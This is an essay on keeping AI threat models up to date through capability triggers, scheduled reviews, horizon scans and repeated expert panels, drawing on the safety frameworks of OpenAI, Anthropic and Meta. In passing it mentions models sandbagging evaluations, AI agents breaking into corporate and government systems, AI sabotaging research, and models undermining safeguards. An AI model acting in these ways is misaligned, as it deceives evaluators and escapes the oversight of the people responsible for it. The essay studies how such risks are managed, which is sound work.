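On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. Most triggers require evidence of danger, but this one applies when there is not enough evidence of safety. OpenAI's staff therefore had 25 more days to act than if they had waited for confirmation.

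Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly reversed the burden of proof. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, they had to treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold. Anthropic warned that this could last a long time, because staff might be unable to show either that a model was close to the threshold or that it was far from it.

Under this standard, the result depends on how much testing the developer does as well as on what the model can do. In the invoice-fraud log, the assistant finished none of 50 simulated exchanges unaided, and three successes would have overturned the assumption. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

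p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the assistant fails all 50 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%, just under the 6% that the developer was worried about. If it fails all 20 of 20 attempts, the bound is 13.9%, and the developer can't rule out the danger. This seems to me to create the right incentive, since a developer that wants to avoid the alarm has to test more.

The standard has the opposite weakness to the other triggers. Once models saturate the tests, a developer can rule out very little, so every new model triggers a review and the standard no longer helps anyone decide which models need urgent attention.

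Anthropic added a related trigger in March 2025. Whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards, it would reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds and check that the model was far enough below any threshold for which the new safeguards would be too weak. In the fraud example, the developer might limit how many messages an account can send because the assistant has learned to finish exchanges unaided. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the developer would then review every entry in the log, including the one about firms phoning their suppliers, which no test score would have prompted it to review.

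The weakness is that a developer can delay the review by putting off the upgrade that triggers it, for instance because the upgrade is expensive. Anthropic has also stopped specifying lists of controls for future capability levels because it found them too rigid, so it would now be harder to tell when an upgrade had taken place.

### A worked example on a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Suppose a developer reviews its threat models whenever any company's model scores at least 5 points above the last reviewed model, starting from GPT-5.

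| Model | Release date | Score | Rise since last reviewed model | Days since last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Starting point | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | 5.6 | 182 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 5.7 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 5.7 | 133 |

A six-monthly calendar starting on the same day would have put reviews on 7 February and 7 August 2026. The February review would have come only two days after the trigger, but the April jump would have gone unreviewed for 106 days. Astra, released 27 days after the August review, would not have been reviewed until February 2027.

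More frequent reviews would not necessarily have helped. The index rose 17 points in 392 days, or 5 points about every 115 days, which might suggest a review every four months. Those reviews would have fallen on 7 December, 7 April and 7 August. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days after the April date, so it would still have gone unreviewed for 106 days.

The trigger is less precise than the table makes it look. All three rises exceed 5 points by less than one point. If Epoch lowered its estimate for Astra from 167 to 166, or raised its estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro by one point to 162.3, the rise would be 4.7 points and there would be no review in September. The developer would then not have had to review its threat models for a model that OpenAI had just placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

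A developer using such a rule should therefore decide in advance how to handle revisions to the index. It should compare both models on the same edition, and a later correction should be able to start a review but not cancel one already under way.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose each new score has a standard error of one point, the errors are independent, and the score of the last reviewed model is exact. A new model that is really 6 points better than that model then has about a 16% chance of scoring below the 5-point trigger. If it is really 3 points better, it has about a 2% chance of triggering a review by mistake. Because the rule uses the best score from any company, the chance of a false alarm grows with each model released. If ten models that are really 3 points better come out, the chance that at least one causes a false alarm is about 21%.

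Lowering the trigger to 4 points would cut the chance of missing the 6-point improvement to about 2%, but would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from the ten weaker models to about 82%. The extra false alarms are tolerable if the first response is quick. At 4 points, someone could spend a day checking which entries in the assumptions log depend on the model's abilities. A full review could wait for a 5-point jump or until the check finds an entry that no longer holds. If every alarm led to a month of testing, staff would soon start ignoring them.

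Some false alarms come from real improvements that barely affect the threat under review. A model may gain 5 points by getting better at mathematics, which does little to help a fraudster who needs a clerk to trust an email. The quick check should catch these cases as well as measurement errors.

Misses are harder to catch because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. For example, a 5-point rule on a general index would have missed Anthropic's internal Model 2, because its large gain was on the test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. A developer can reduce misses by giving each serious threat model its own trigger, based on the ability most relevant to it, and using the general index as a backstop.

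A review can also start too late. In the index example, a review starts when a model is released, but by then the developer's own staff may have been using it for weeks. OpenAI warned about Astra 27 days before its release. But a developer that watches only its own models will miss a rival's release that gives attackers a better model. Two of the three reviews in the example followed OpenAI releases and one followed an Anthropic release.

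Even a carefully defined threshold can suit one threat model but not another. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met by a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In July 2026 the company clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This makes sense if the concern is runaway acceleration. But the risk that AI systems could sabotage the research they carry out depends on how much of the work they do, and that could rise a long way without the threshold being met.

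### Combining triggers with a calendar

Capability triggers also miss changes unrelated to a new model, so developers need scheduled reviews as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives developers credit for having both. It scored Anthropic 100% on how often it commits to evaluating its models, because Anthropic specified both a time interval and a change in compute. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for promising to evaluate every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft got 75%, G42 and Magic 50%, and Google DeepMind 10%. The other six, including OpenAI and Meta, got 0%.

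These scores are a poor guide to the situation in late 2026. Anthropic's perfect score is based on the rule it has since dropped, and according to Zhu, Naver has replaced its sixfold rule too. The assessment also covers written promises rather than conduct, and OpenAI, which scored zero, went on to warn about Astra before its release. Still, unlike a record of good decisions, a written rule lets outsiders tell when a developer has failed to act.

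There is some evidence on how the two parts should fit together from a different setting. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) follows one firm's AI agent through 14 rounds of evaluation and three deliberate updates. The firm knew about the updates in advance and could test after each one. The agent's performance also moved for reasons that the firm's change log did not explain, and only regular testing could pick that up. If P is the uncertainty (as a variance) just after the last evaluation and q is the variance added each week by unexplained movement, the uncertainty after h weeks is:

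standard deviation = √(P + qh)

For the agent's rate of critical failures, this came to 1.9 percentage points after four weeks, 2.4 after eight and 2.9 after twelve. The rate varied by only about four points over the whole period, so after a quarter without testing, the firm could not have said whether the rate was near the top or the bottom of that range. On the study's broader measure of performance, a change as large as the biggest update's could have gone unnoticed after about five weeks without testing.

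Fourteen rounds are too few to estimate q well, and an agent's failure rate is not a threat model, so nobody should adopt five weeks as a review interval. But threat model reviews can be split between triggers and a calendar in the same way. Triggers can handle changes the developer knows about, such as a new model or tool, and the time between scheduled reviews should depend on how fast things change unannounced. For the fraud log, it should depend more on how fast the habits of clerks and criminals change than on when AI models are released.

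A developer also has to decide whether a triggered review restarts the clock for scheduled reviews. In the index example, restarting a six-month clock each time would have produced three reviews by September 2026, all of them triggered. Keeping the original dates would have produced five. The clock should restart only for the entries that somebody re-examined, because a review prompted by a new model will probably concentrate on what the model can do, and the survey of customer firms may get no attention. At Anthropic, an off-cycle update about one model does not postpone the next Risk Report.

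## Horizon scans for changes that no test yet measures

Triggers and scheduled reviews only work if somebody already knows what to look for. A developer can test every new model for its help with invoice fraud and consult banks twice a year, yet still miss a change missing from its threat model, such as accounting software that starts paying invoices without a clerk's approval. A horizon scan is a structured search for early signs of such changes. Biologists and ecologists have run scans for years and published their methods, so AI developers don't need to invent their own.

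### From 83 issues to 20

In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) looked for bioengineering developments that were novel, plausible and likely to have a large impact. They described every step and published the anonymous score sheets, so their scan is a good one to copy.

Whoever runs a scan has to set the question and the time span first. Kemp and colleagues looked more than ten years ahead. A developer could ask a narrower question, such as what might happen in the next two years that would make one of its threat models wrong or open a route to harm that none of them covers. Two years leaves time to build a safeguard, while guesses about AI ten years ahead are probably of little use. The question should also stay the same from one scan to the next. Kemp and colleagues used a wider definition of bioengineering than an earlier scan had, and two of their final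 20 issues would not have qualified under the old one.

Next, the organisers collect signals. Six experts recruited a panel of 38 people from six continents, about half of whom had taken part in the earlier scan. The experts asked each panellist for two to five specific developments, such as one emerging change in regulation, rather than broad topics. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist, 2019), by the organisers of a yearly conservation scan, gives similar advice and uses invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic as an example of a good issue.

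A panel can only report what its members come across. Kemp and colleagues admit that theirs had too few people from industry, policy and affected communities. A developer scanning for changes in invoice fraud would want a panel that includes bank investigators, accountants and people from firms that write payment software, as well as AI researchers. Software can add signals that no panellist has noticed. *Horizon Scanning in Tissue Engineering Using Citation Network Analysis* proposes searching the citations between scientific papers, partly because experts can't keep up with the volume of research. But a citation network covers only published work, so it won't pick up a new habit among criminals.

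Merging duplicates left 83 issues. A careless merge can lose information. For example, the organisers might put both "cheaper voice cloning" and "better live translation" under "better impersonation", although voice cloning affects phone checks and translation affects which countries fraudsters can work from. The organisers should keep the original wording of each submission.

The panellists then gave every issue a single score out of 1,000 for novelty, plausibility and impact combined, and the organisers kept the top 41. They had considered three separate scores but decided that the extra work would bring little benefit. A developer should probably use separate scores, because a combined score doesn't show why an issue did badly. An issue may score low because it is far-fetched or because everyone in biology already knows about it, and in the second case the developer's threat model may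 still have left it out. On average, about 70% of the panel had already heard of each issue on the shortlist, so the scan mostly gathered things that many specialists knew, which is what a team of AI evaluators needs. That team should define "novel" as "not yet covered by our tests or our assumptions log".

In October 2019, 25 of the 38 original scorers met in Cambridge. They discussed each shortlisted issue for about ten minutes, then scored the shortlist again. At least two people had researched each issue beforehand as "cynics", and whoever had proposed it had to keep quiet until three others had spoken. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but some of the change may have come from the absence of the other 13 scorers.

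The organisers also secretly appointed devil's advocates, including two people asked to propose more speculative issues. Four of the nine issues these two proposed reached the final list. Kemp and colleagues call this disproportionately successful, since the average was about one listed issue for every two participants. However, the two also proposed more issues than most participants. At the average rate, about two of their nine would have made the list, and four or more would have done so by chance roughly one time in seven. Appointing devil's advocates takes almost no effort, so the practice is still reasonable to copy.

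The final list is unranked to avoid a false impression of precision. Two of the issues that the panel expected to matter within five years now bear on AI threat models. One is the use of machine learning to help design proteins for a chosen function. The other is "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers and may not ask what the experiments are for.

A scan can be cheap. The conservation scan had a yearly budget of £9,000 and often cost less, though that figure presumably leaves out most of the experts' time. The bioengineering paper came out almost eight months after the workshop, so a developer should start using the list from its own scan the day after the meeting instead of waiting for publication.

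### Sorting the survivors

Kemp and colleagues stopped at a list because they wanted to prompt research and discussion. A developer has to go further and give every surviving item a place, or the list will end up in a slide deck that nobody opens again. An item can change an assumption or add a new one, it can become an indicator for an assumption already in the log, or it can go on a watch list, which holds developments that are too uncertain or too hard to measure for now. These invented items show how the sorting might work for invoice fraud:

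| Item from the scan | Where it goes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting software pays some invoices without a clerk | New assumption: "a clerk approves every change of bank details" | The customer security manager adds a question to the next survey |
| Suppliers let AI agents answer their phones | Existing assumption about ringing the supplier | The evaluation lead tests whether such an agent will confirm a false account number |
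| Criminals sell kits that combine an assistant with stolen invoices | Indicator for "the fraudsters are established groups" | The threat intelligence lead counts new advertisements each month |
| Firms' AI agents negotiate payment terms with each other | Watch list | The owner looks again in April 2027, or as soon as a major software supplier offers the feature |

The second item makes it more urgent to fix a known gap in the log, because the share of firms that phone the supplier could stay at 81% even as the calls become useless.

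A watch-list entry needs an owner, a next review date, an observation that would promote it, and a condition for removing it. Without removal conditions, the list only grows, and people eventually stop reading it.

### What earlier scans got right

The conservation scan has run long enough for its organisers to check its early results. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) searched the scientific literature and the news to see what had happened to the 15 topics from their first scan, in 2009. Five topics, among them microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, seemed to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect and three had not emerged. Kemp and colleagues also cite a review that found a long-running expert forecast in health to be accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

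These are good results for speculative lists. But Sutherland and colleagues assessed their own work, and news coverage reflects attention as well as effects. A scan might itself generate some of the coverage that its organisers later count as success.

Predicting when an issue will matter seems harder than identifying it. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reports the scan that Kemp's team later repeated. It listed "platform technologies to address emerging disease pandemics" among the issues most relevant in more than ten years. Less than three years later, developers were adapting such platforms to make Covid-19 vaccines. The panel had identified the right issue, but a reader who waited until 2027 to revisit it would have been too late. Items on a watch list should therefore return for review when new observations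 warrant it, with a fixed date only as a backup.

None of these checks shows what the scans missed. If h important developments were on the list and m were not, the scan caught a share of:

h / (h + m)

If we count both moderate and widespread effects in the conservation review, the scan caught 11 important developments (h). If it missed another 11, it caught half of the total, and if it missed 99, it caught a tenth. Nobody has counted the misses (m). This limits what the review can show, but the organisers of the first scan never claimed to be exhaustive, according to the British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010*.

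A developer can get a rough idea of m by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams scan the same question without talking to each other. If the first finds 20 relevant items, the second finds 15 and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 different items, so an estimated 30 remain unseen. The true number is probably higher, because the two teams are likely to read the same papers and overlook the same things. Keeping the rejected items also helps, because after a year someone can check whether any of them turned out to matter and whether the changes that surprised the developer had been on the long list.

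### OpenAI's watch list

OpenAI keeps something close to a public watch list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April that year, separates Tracked Categories, which the company measures for each major release, from Research Categories, which it studies because they might lead to severe harm later. A capability has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it. The last column applies them to invoice fraud:

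| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the AI to severe harm | No, though the path to smaller losses is clear |
| Measurable | Tests that closely follow the potential for that harm | Perhaps, using simulated exchanges |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Yes, if exchanges become cheap enough |
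| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | No, since losses build up and banks can respond |

Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement met all five. The Research Categories were long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

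The second criterion makes a separate list necessary, because a danger that nobody can measure would otherwise have no place in the framework, however serious it was. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, for example, from the tracked list to the research list, explaining that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material remain high.

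For some Research Categories, OpenAI has agreed on a response in advance, a practice worth copying. If evaluators find that a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI plans either to use testing methods that overcome this or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. But the framework says only that OpenAI will review these categories "periodically", and it doesn't specify what evidence would lead OpenAI to promote a particular one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a category hasn't been promoted because the evidence is lacking or because nobody has looked at it.

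The list has been a good forecast so far. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and three other developers broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. More than a year earlier, OpenAI had named long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as areas to study, but this did not prevent the breaches.

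In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, previously a tracked category, from its Preparedness Framework. The company said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that would cover persuasion instead: its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

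In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but objects that OpenAI did not even keep it as a Research Category. He has a point, because an item only needs the potential to "cause or contribute to" severe harm to be on that list. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). So the company did think that persuasion could contribute to a severe attack, at least when a model uses it as one step.

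### Workshops and scenarios

Meta designs new tests whenever its expert workshops identify a new catastrophic outcome or a new route to one. For some kinds of catastrophe, the workshops have to include government officials, who know things the company does not. Meta also keeps a list, similar to OpenAI's Research Categories, of possible outcomes that need more research before anyone can measure them.

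Turning a scenario directly into a test makes sense when the danger depends on what the AI can do, but works less well for changes outside the AI. If the workshop's experts warned that firms were about to stop phoning their suppliers, no test of Meta's models would show whether the experts were right. An indicator would suit that warning better.

Scenarios are more useful when they differ in ways that matter to the threat model. The UK's Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. They vary factors such as what the AI can do, who owns and can access it, how well safety measures work, and what the public thinks. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* did not rely on numerical forecasts because they can leave out the effects of new laws, public acceptance, or several AI systems working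 together.

The government wanted policies that would work in different futures, but a developer can use the same scenarios to check an assumptions log. The owner of each entry asks whether it would still be true in each scenario. An entry that would be false in four of the five needs an indicator soon, while one that would be false only in a single unlikely scenario can wait on the watch list. The scenarios need checking too, since they start from 2023, when AI agents frequently got stuck in loops.

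People writing scenarios tend to return to familiar stories. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests avoiding this by choosing a few either-or questions for each type of crisis. For AI and biology, the questions are whether anybody intends harm, whether the user has authority to use the AI for that purpose, and whether few or many people have the capability. These three questions give eight combinations of answers, including an accident in a laboratory that had authority to use the AI, which a threat model built around malicious novices would omit. In the fraud example, the equivalent would be a firm's own assistant changing a supplier's bank details by mistake.

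### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has already happened and explain how it came about. They can voice doubts more easily because they don't have to argue that the disaster is likely. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, applies the method to cyber, biological and chemical attacks. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first such event, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

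One of the authors, Stephen Casper, told the Harvard Gazette that they count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They chose these thresholds because some AI laws use them. He expects the AI in the first major event to be either a poorly safeguarded model that its developer controls or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

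The fixed threshold for harm is a strength because it will let people tell whether a major event has occurred. The term "poorly safeguarded" is less clear. Almost any safeguard that failed will look poor after an attack, so somebody should write down beforehand which developers' safeguards count as good.

Predictions about the first attack also can't be checked until it happens, and if the warnings work, it may never happen. A developer therefore needs to find the underlying claims that it can check sooner. Casper gives a useful one when he says that open models stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. A developer could record that in an assumptions log and check it in January. If no open model had come close by then, developers would have more time than he expected.

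### The dispute over narrow scope

OpenAI's framework excludes any harm too small to meet its definition of "severe". An attack that killed 60 people would be a major event by the Belfer Center's standard, but OpenAI's definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Their thresholds for economic damage differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, argues that choices like this leave whole classes of risk with no one responsible for them. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and found four filters that determine which risks stay in the frameworks the companies write for themselves: whether a risk is measurable, severe and auditable, and how much managing it would harm the company's competitive position.

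Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI dropped it from the list in April 2025. In May 2026, in response to legal requirements in California and the EU, it published a separate document that covered "harmful manipulation", which is much the same risk. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, and he thinks regulators had begun to influence the list.

The paper is a preprint that Maynard reworked from a draft he produced with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so a careful reader should check its comparisons against the original documents. The removal of persuasion is easy to confirm in OpenAI's changelog. "Orphan" is a little strong for that case, since OpenAI assigned the risk to other policies and teams. But those arrangements had no published thresholds or advance commitments, so outsiders had little to hold the company to.

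OpenAI says that it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety measures address many lesser harms. Meta likewise describes its framework as one part of a wider governance system. The argument for a high bar is fair because a tracked category can hold up a release, and if dozens of minor harms could do the same, staff would have less time for the few that could kill thousands of people.

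The argument is weaker for harms that grow gradually. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects AI's effect on extremist groups to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, who said it had used leading AI systems to improve its operations in many small ways. None of these uses has reached catastrophic scale, but the researcher warns that small gains can add up to new abilities. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) goes further and asks developers to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

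Some risks don't depend on any one model's abilities. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, alongside dangerous capabilities and weaponisation. Even perfect tests of its own model would not show a developer whether pressure from rivals was making every company cut corners.

The developers' argument justifies a short list of risks that can stop a release, but not a narrow scan. A wide scan takes little effort, and most of what it finds will never need a threshold. If an item falls outside the framework, the company can still publish who is now responsible for it, what they will track and what would return it to the framework. If OpenAI had done this for persuasion in April 2025, it would have had a year of comparable evidence when the subject returned in May 2026.

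## Repeating expert panels

A developer can learn from a horizon scan that criminals may start selling kits for invoice fraud, but not how many people would use one or how much more they would steal. Threat models often depend on numbers like these, which usually nobody has measured, so developers commonly ask specialists to estimate them. The estimates go out of date, so the developer has to ask again and then work out whether a new answer reflects a change in the danger or only a change in who took part.

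### How a panel reaches a number

When specialists estimate a figure together, the most senior or most talkative person tends to set it. Structured methods avoid this by having everyone estimate privately first. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes the Delphi method, in which the organiser shares a summary of the private estimates, runs one or more further rounds, and then combines the final answers mathematically.

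The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Each panellist researches the question and gives four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. For example, a bank investigator might estimate that between 1 and 12 of every 100 fraudulent requests written with AI would succeed, with a best guess of 4 and 80% confidence. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the panellists' reasons, after which each panellist privately gives a second set of figures. The investigator might raise the top of her range if an AI researcher has described how well assistants now handle a clerk's follow-up questions. The organiser combines the second estimates, so the panellists don't have to agree.

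Asking for a range is meant to reduce overconfidence. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average, and that combining several people's judgements is almost always better than relying on one. The IDEA protocol has also helped groups predict which research findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the work, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. Its authors helped to develop IDEA, so they aren't neutral, but predictions about replication can at least be checked against the results, unlike estimates of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The evidence therefore supports structured panels over informal ones, but is little guide to how accurate any particular estimate of AI risk is.

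A third method, the Cooke protocol, adds questions whose answers the organiser already knows and gives more weight to people who do well on them. A developer could include a few such questions in any panel with little extra work.

### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, used IDEA to estimate how AI changes the losses from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each of which estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The team first set baseline values that assume attackers get little or no help from AI. For each of five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, experts then estimated how these values would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the task.

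Expert panels take a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms has ten factors, so each expert makes up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and reasons for each estimate. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only the ransomware scenario, and the team used language models to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios.

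Because the experts also gave estimates for AI that did not exist yet, a developer can look up the estimate that matches a new model's benchmark score without reconvening the panel. This works until models saturate the benchmark or something else that affects the estimates changes, such as how well small firms back up their data.

With only nine experts, individual mistakes matter. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one factor. An organiser should query such answers before combining them. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as tasks got harder. The panel was therefore least reliable on the more capable AI that a forward-looking threat model needs to cover. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions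 at this stage.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Simulated experts also complicate repeat rounds, because switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which SaferAI used, to a newer model would amount to replacing the whole panel. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed.

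### A threshold already crossed

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The researchers also asked for conditional estimates, meaning what the risk would be if some specified thing happened:

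| Condition | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies add protection against jailbreaks and the law requires DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The median participant did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Because the experts thought this result would matter so much, the researchers then measured how teams of virologists performed on the test. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second capability in the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, earlier than expected.

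The panel's timing was wrong by at least five years, but its conditional estimate was still useful because it identified a test worth running. It's less clear what the overall estimate should be now. If the experts meant what they said, it should have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that when the institute surveyed 77 other forecasters some time after August 2025, their median was no higher than 0.3%. This was even though the survey used a slightly broader definition, which also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

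Perhaps the second group hadn't heard about the test result, or thought less of the test once an AI had passed it. Or perhaps they would have given lower estimates even before the result. Asking the original 68 people the same question again would help separate these explanations.

### Choices in a repeat round

The core questions and their definitions should stay the same word for word, because small differences in framing can change what people are estimating. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, forecasters and the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Answering this requires a forecast of panellists' opinions as well as of AI. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its launch report after an error over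 this kind of framing. If a question is badly worded, the organiser should ask the old and new versions together for one round, much as evaluators do when they replace a test.

If an organiser asks about "the risk in 2028" in 2025 and again in 2027, the two answers show how opinion about that year has changed. Asking about "the next twelve months" each time shows whether people think the danger is growing, which is usually what a threat model needs.

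The organiser should also try hard to keep the same people. Parry and colleagues got 65 of their 77 forecasters back after three months, which is a good retention rate. Losing three members would be a serious problem for a panel of nine, like SaferAI's.

It's harder to decide whether returning members should see their old answers. People who see them may repeat them for consistency, while people who don't may give a different number even though their view hasn't changed. LEAP gives some idea of how much answers move. Its panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average among returning experts rose by only 0.2 levels, but 15% of returning participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more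 than one. Some of them had presumably changed their minds, but some of this movement is probably noise.

A reasonable compromise is to collect a fresh answer first, then show the expert the old one and ask them to explain any difference. The organiser should keep both the fresh answer and any correction.

Panels need new members because the threat changes and some old members leave. Jackson and colleagues report that people who know both a specialist field and AI well are especially rare, so a developer may have to recruit whoever is available. Newcomers should answer the core questions privately before reading anyone else's reasons, and the organiser should report their first answers separately. It also helps to record their general outlook on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected very advanced AI before 2030 tended to forecast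 higher benchmark scores. Two recruits with that outlook can raise a small panel's median without any new evidence about the threat.

### Splitting a shift in the median

Suppose the developer in the invoice-fraud example asks nine people how many of every 100 fraudulent requests written with AI would succeed. It asks in March 2026 and again in September. In between, two bank investigators leave and two AI researchers join. These invented answers are the panellists' best guesses:

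| Members | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Seven returning members | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9 |
| Two bank investigators who left | 2, 3 | – |
| Two AI researchers who joined | – | 12, 15 |
| Median of the whole panel | 4 | 8 |
| Median of returning members | 5 | 6 |

The panel's median doubled, which looks alarming. To see why, let M₁ and M₂ be the medians of the whole panel in the two rounds, and R₁ and R₂ the medians of the returning members. Then:

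M₂ − M₁ = (R₂ − R₁) + (R₁ − M₁) + (M₂ − R₂)

The first bracket is the change among returning members, 6 − 5 = 1. The second is the effect of people leaving, 5 − 4 = 1, and the third is the effect of people joining, 8 − 6 = 2. So only one of the four points comes from people who answered both times, and the other three come from changes in membership.

If the developer had decided in advance that a median above 6 would overturn its assumption, the whole panel's median would overturn it, but the returning members' median would not. The developer should still take the newcomers seriously, because they may know something about current assistants that the bank investigators didn't, and nobody can tell what they would have answered in March. It should share the newcomers' reasons with the returning members and ask everyone for another estimate. If the returning members then move towards 12, the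 newcomers probably had good evidence. If they don't, the developer should log a disagreement between two professions, with both medians.

Comparing rounds with different respondents can also hide a real change. Parry and colleagues report that the median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered twice. A footnote implies that the first-round median for all 77 was 0.2%, although the main text gives 0.3%. If the footnote is right, anyone who compared the full first round with the second would have seen no change, even though 26 people had lowered their estimates and nine had raised them.

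### Are experts too slow to be useful?

Like the virology result, the LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 suggests that panels underestimate AI progress. When it opened, the longest AI time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

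The forecast had not failed, since the result was still slightly below the median. But 84% of the increase that the median expert expected in more than eight months had appeared within 18 days. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. If time horizons double every four months instead, the remaining 18 minutes would take about two weeks. (Anyone who answered after 8 May could have seen the new result, so an organiser should record the date of every response.)

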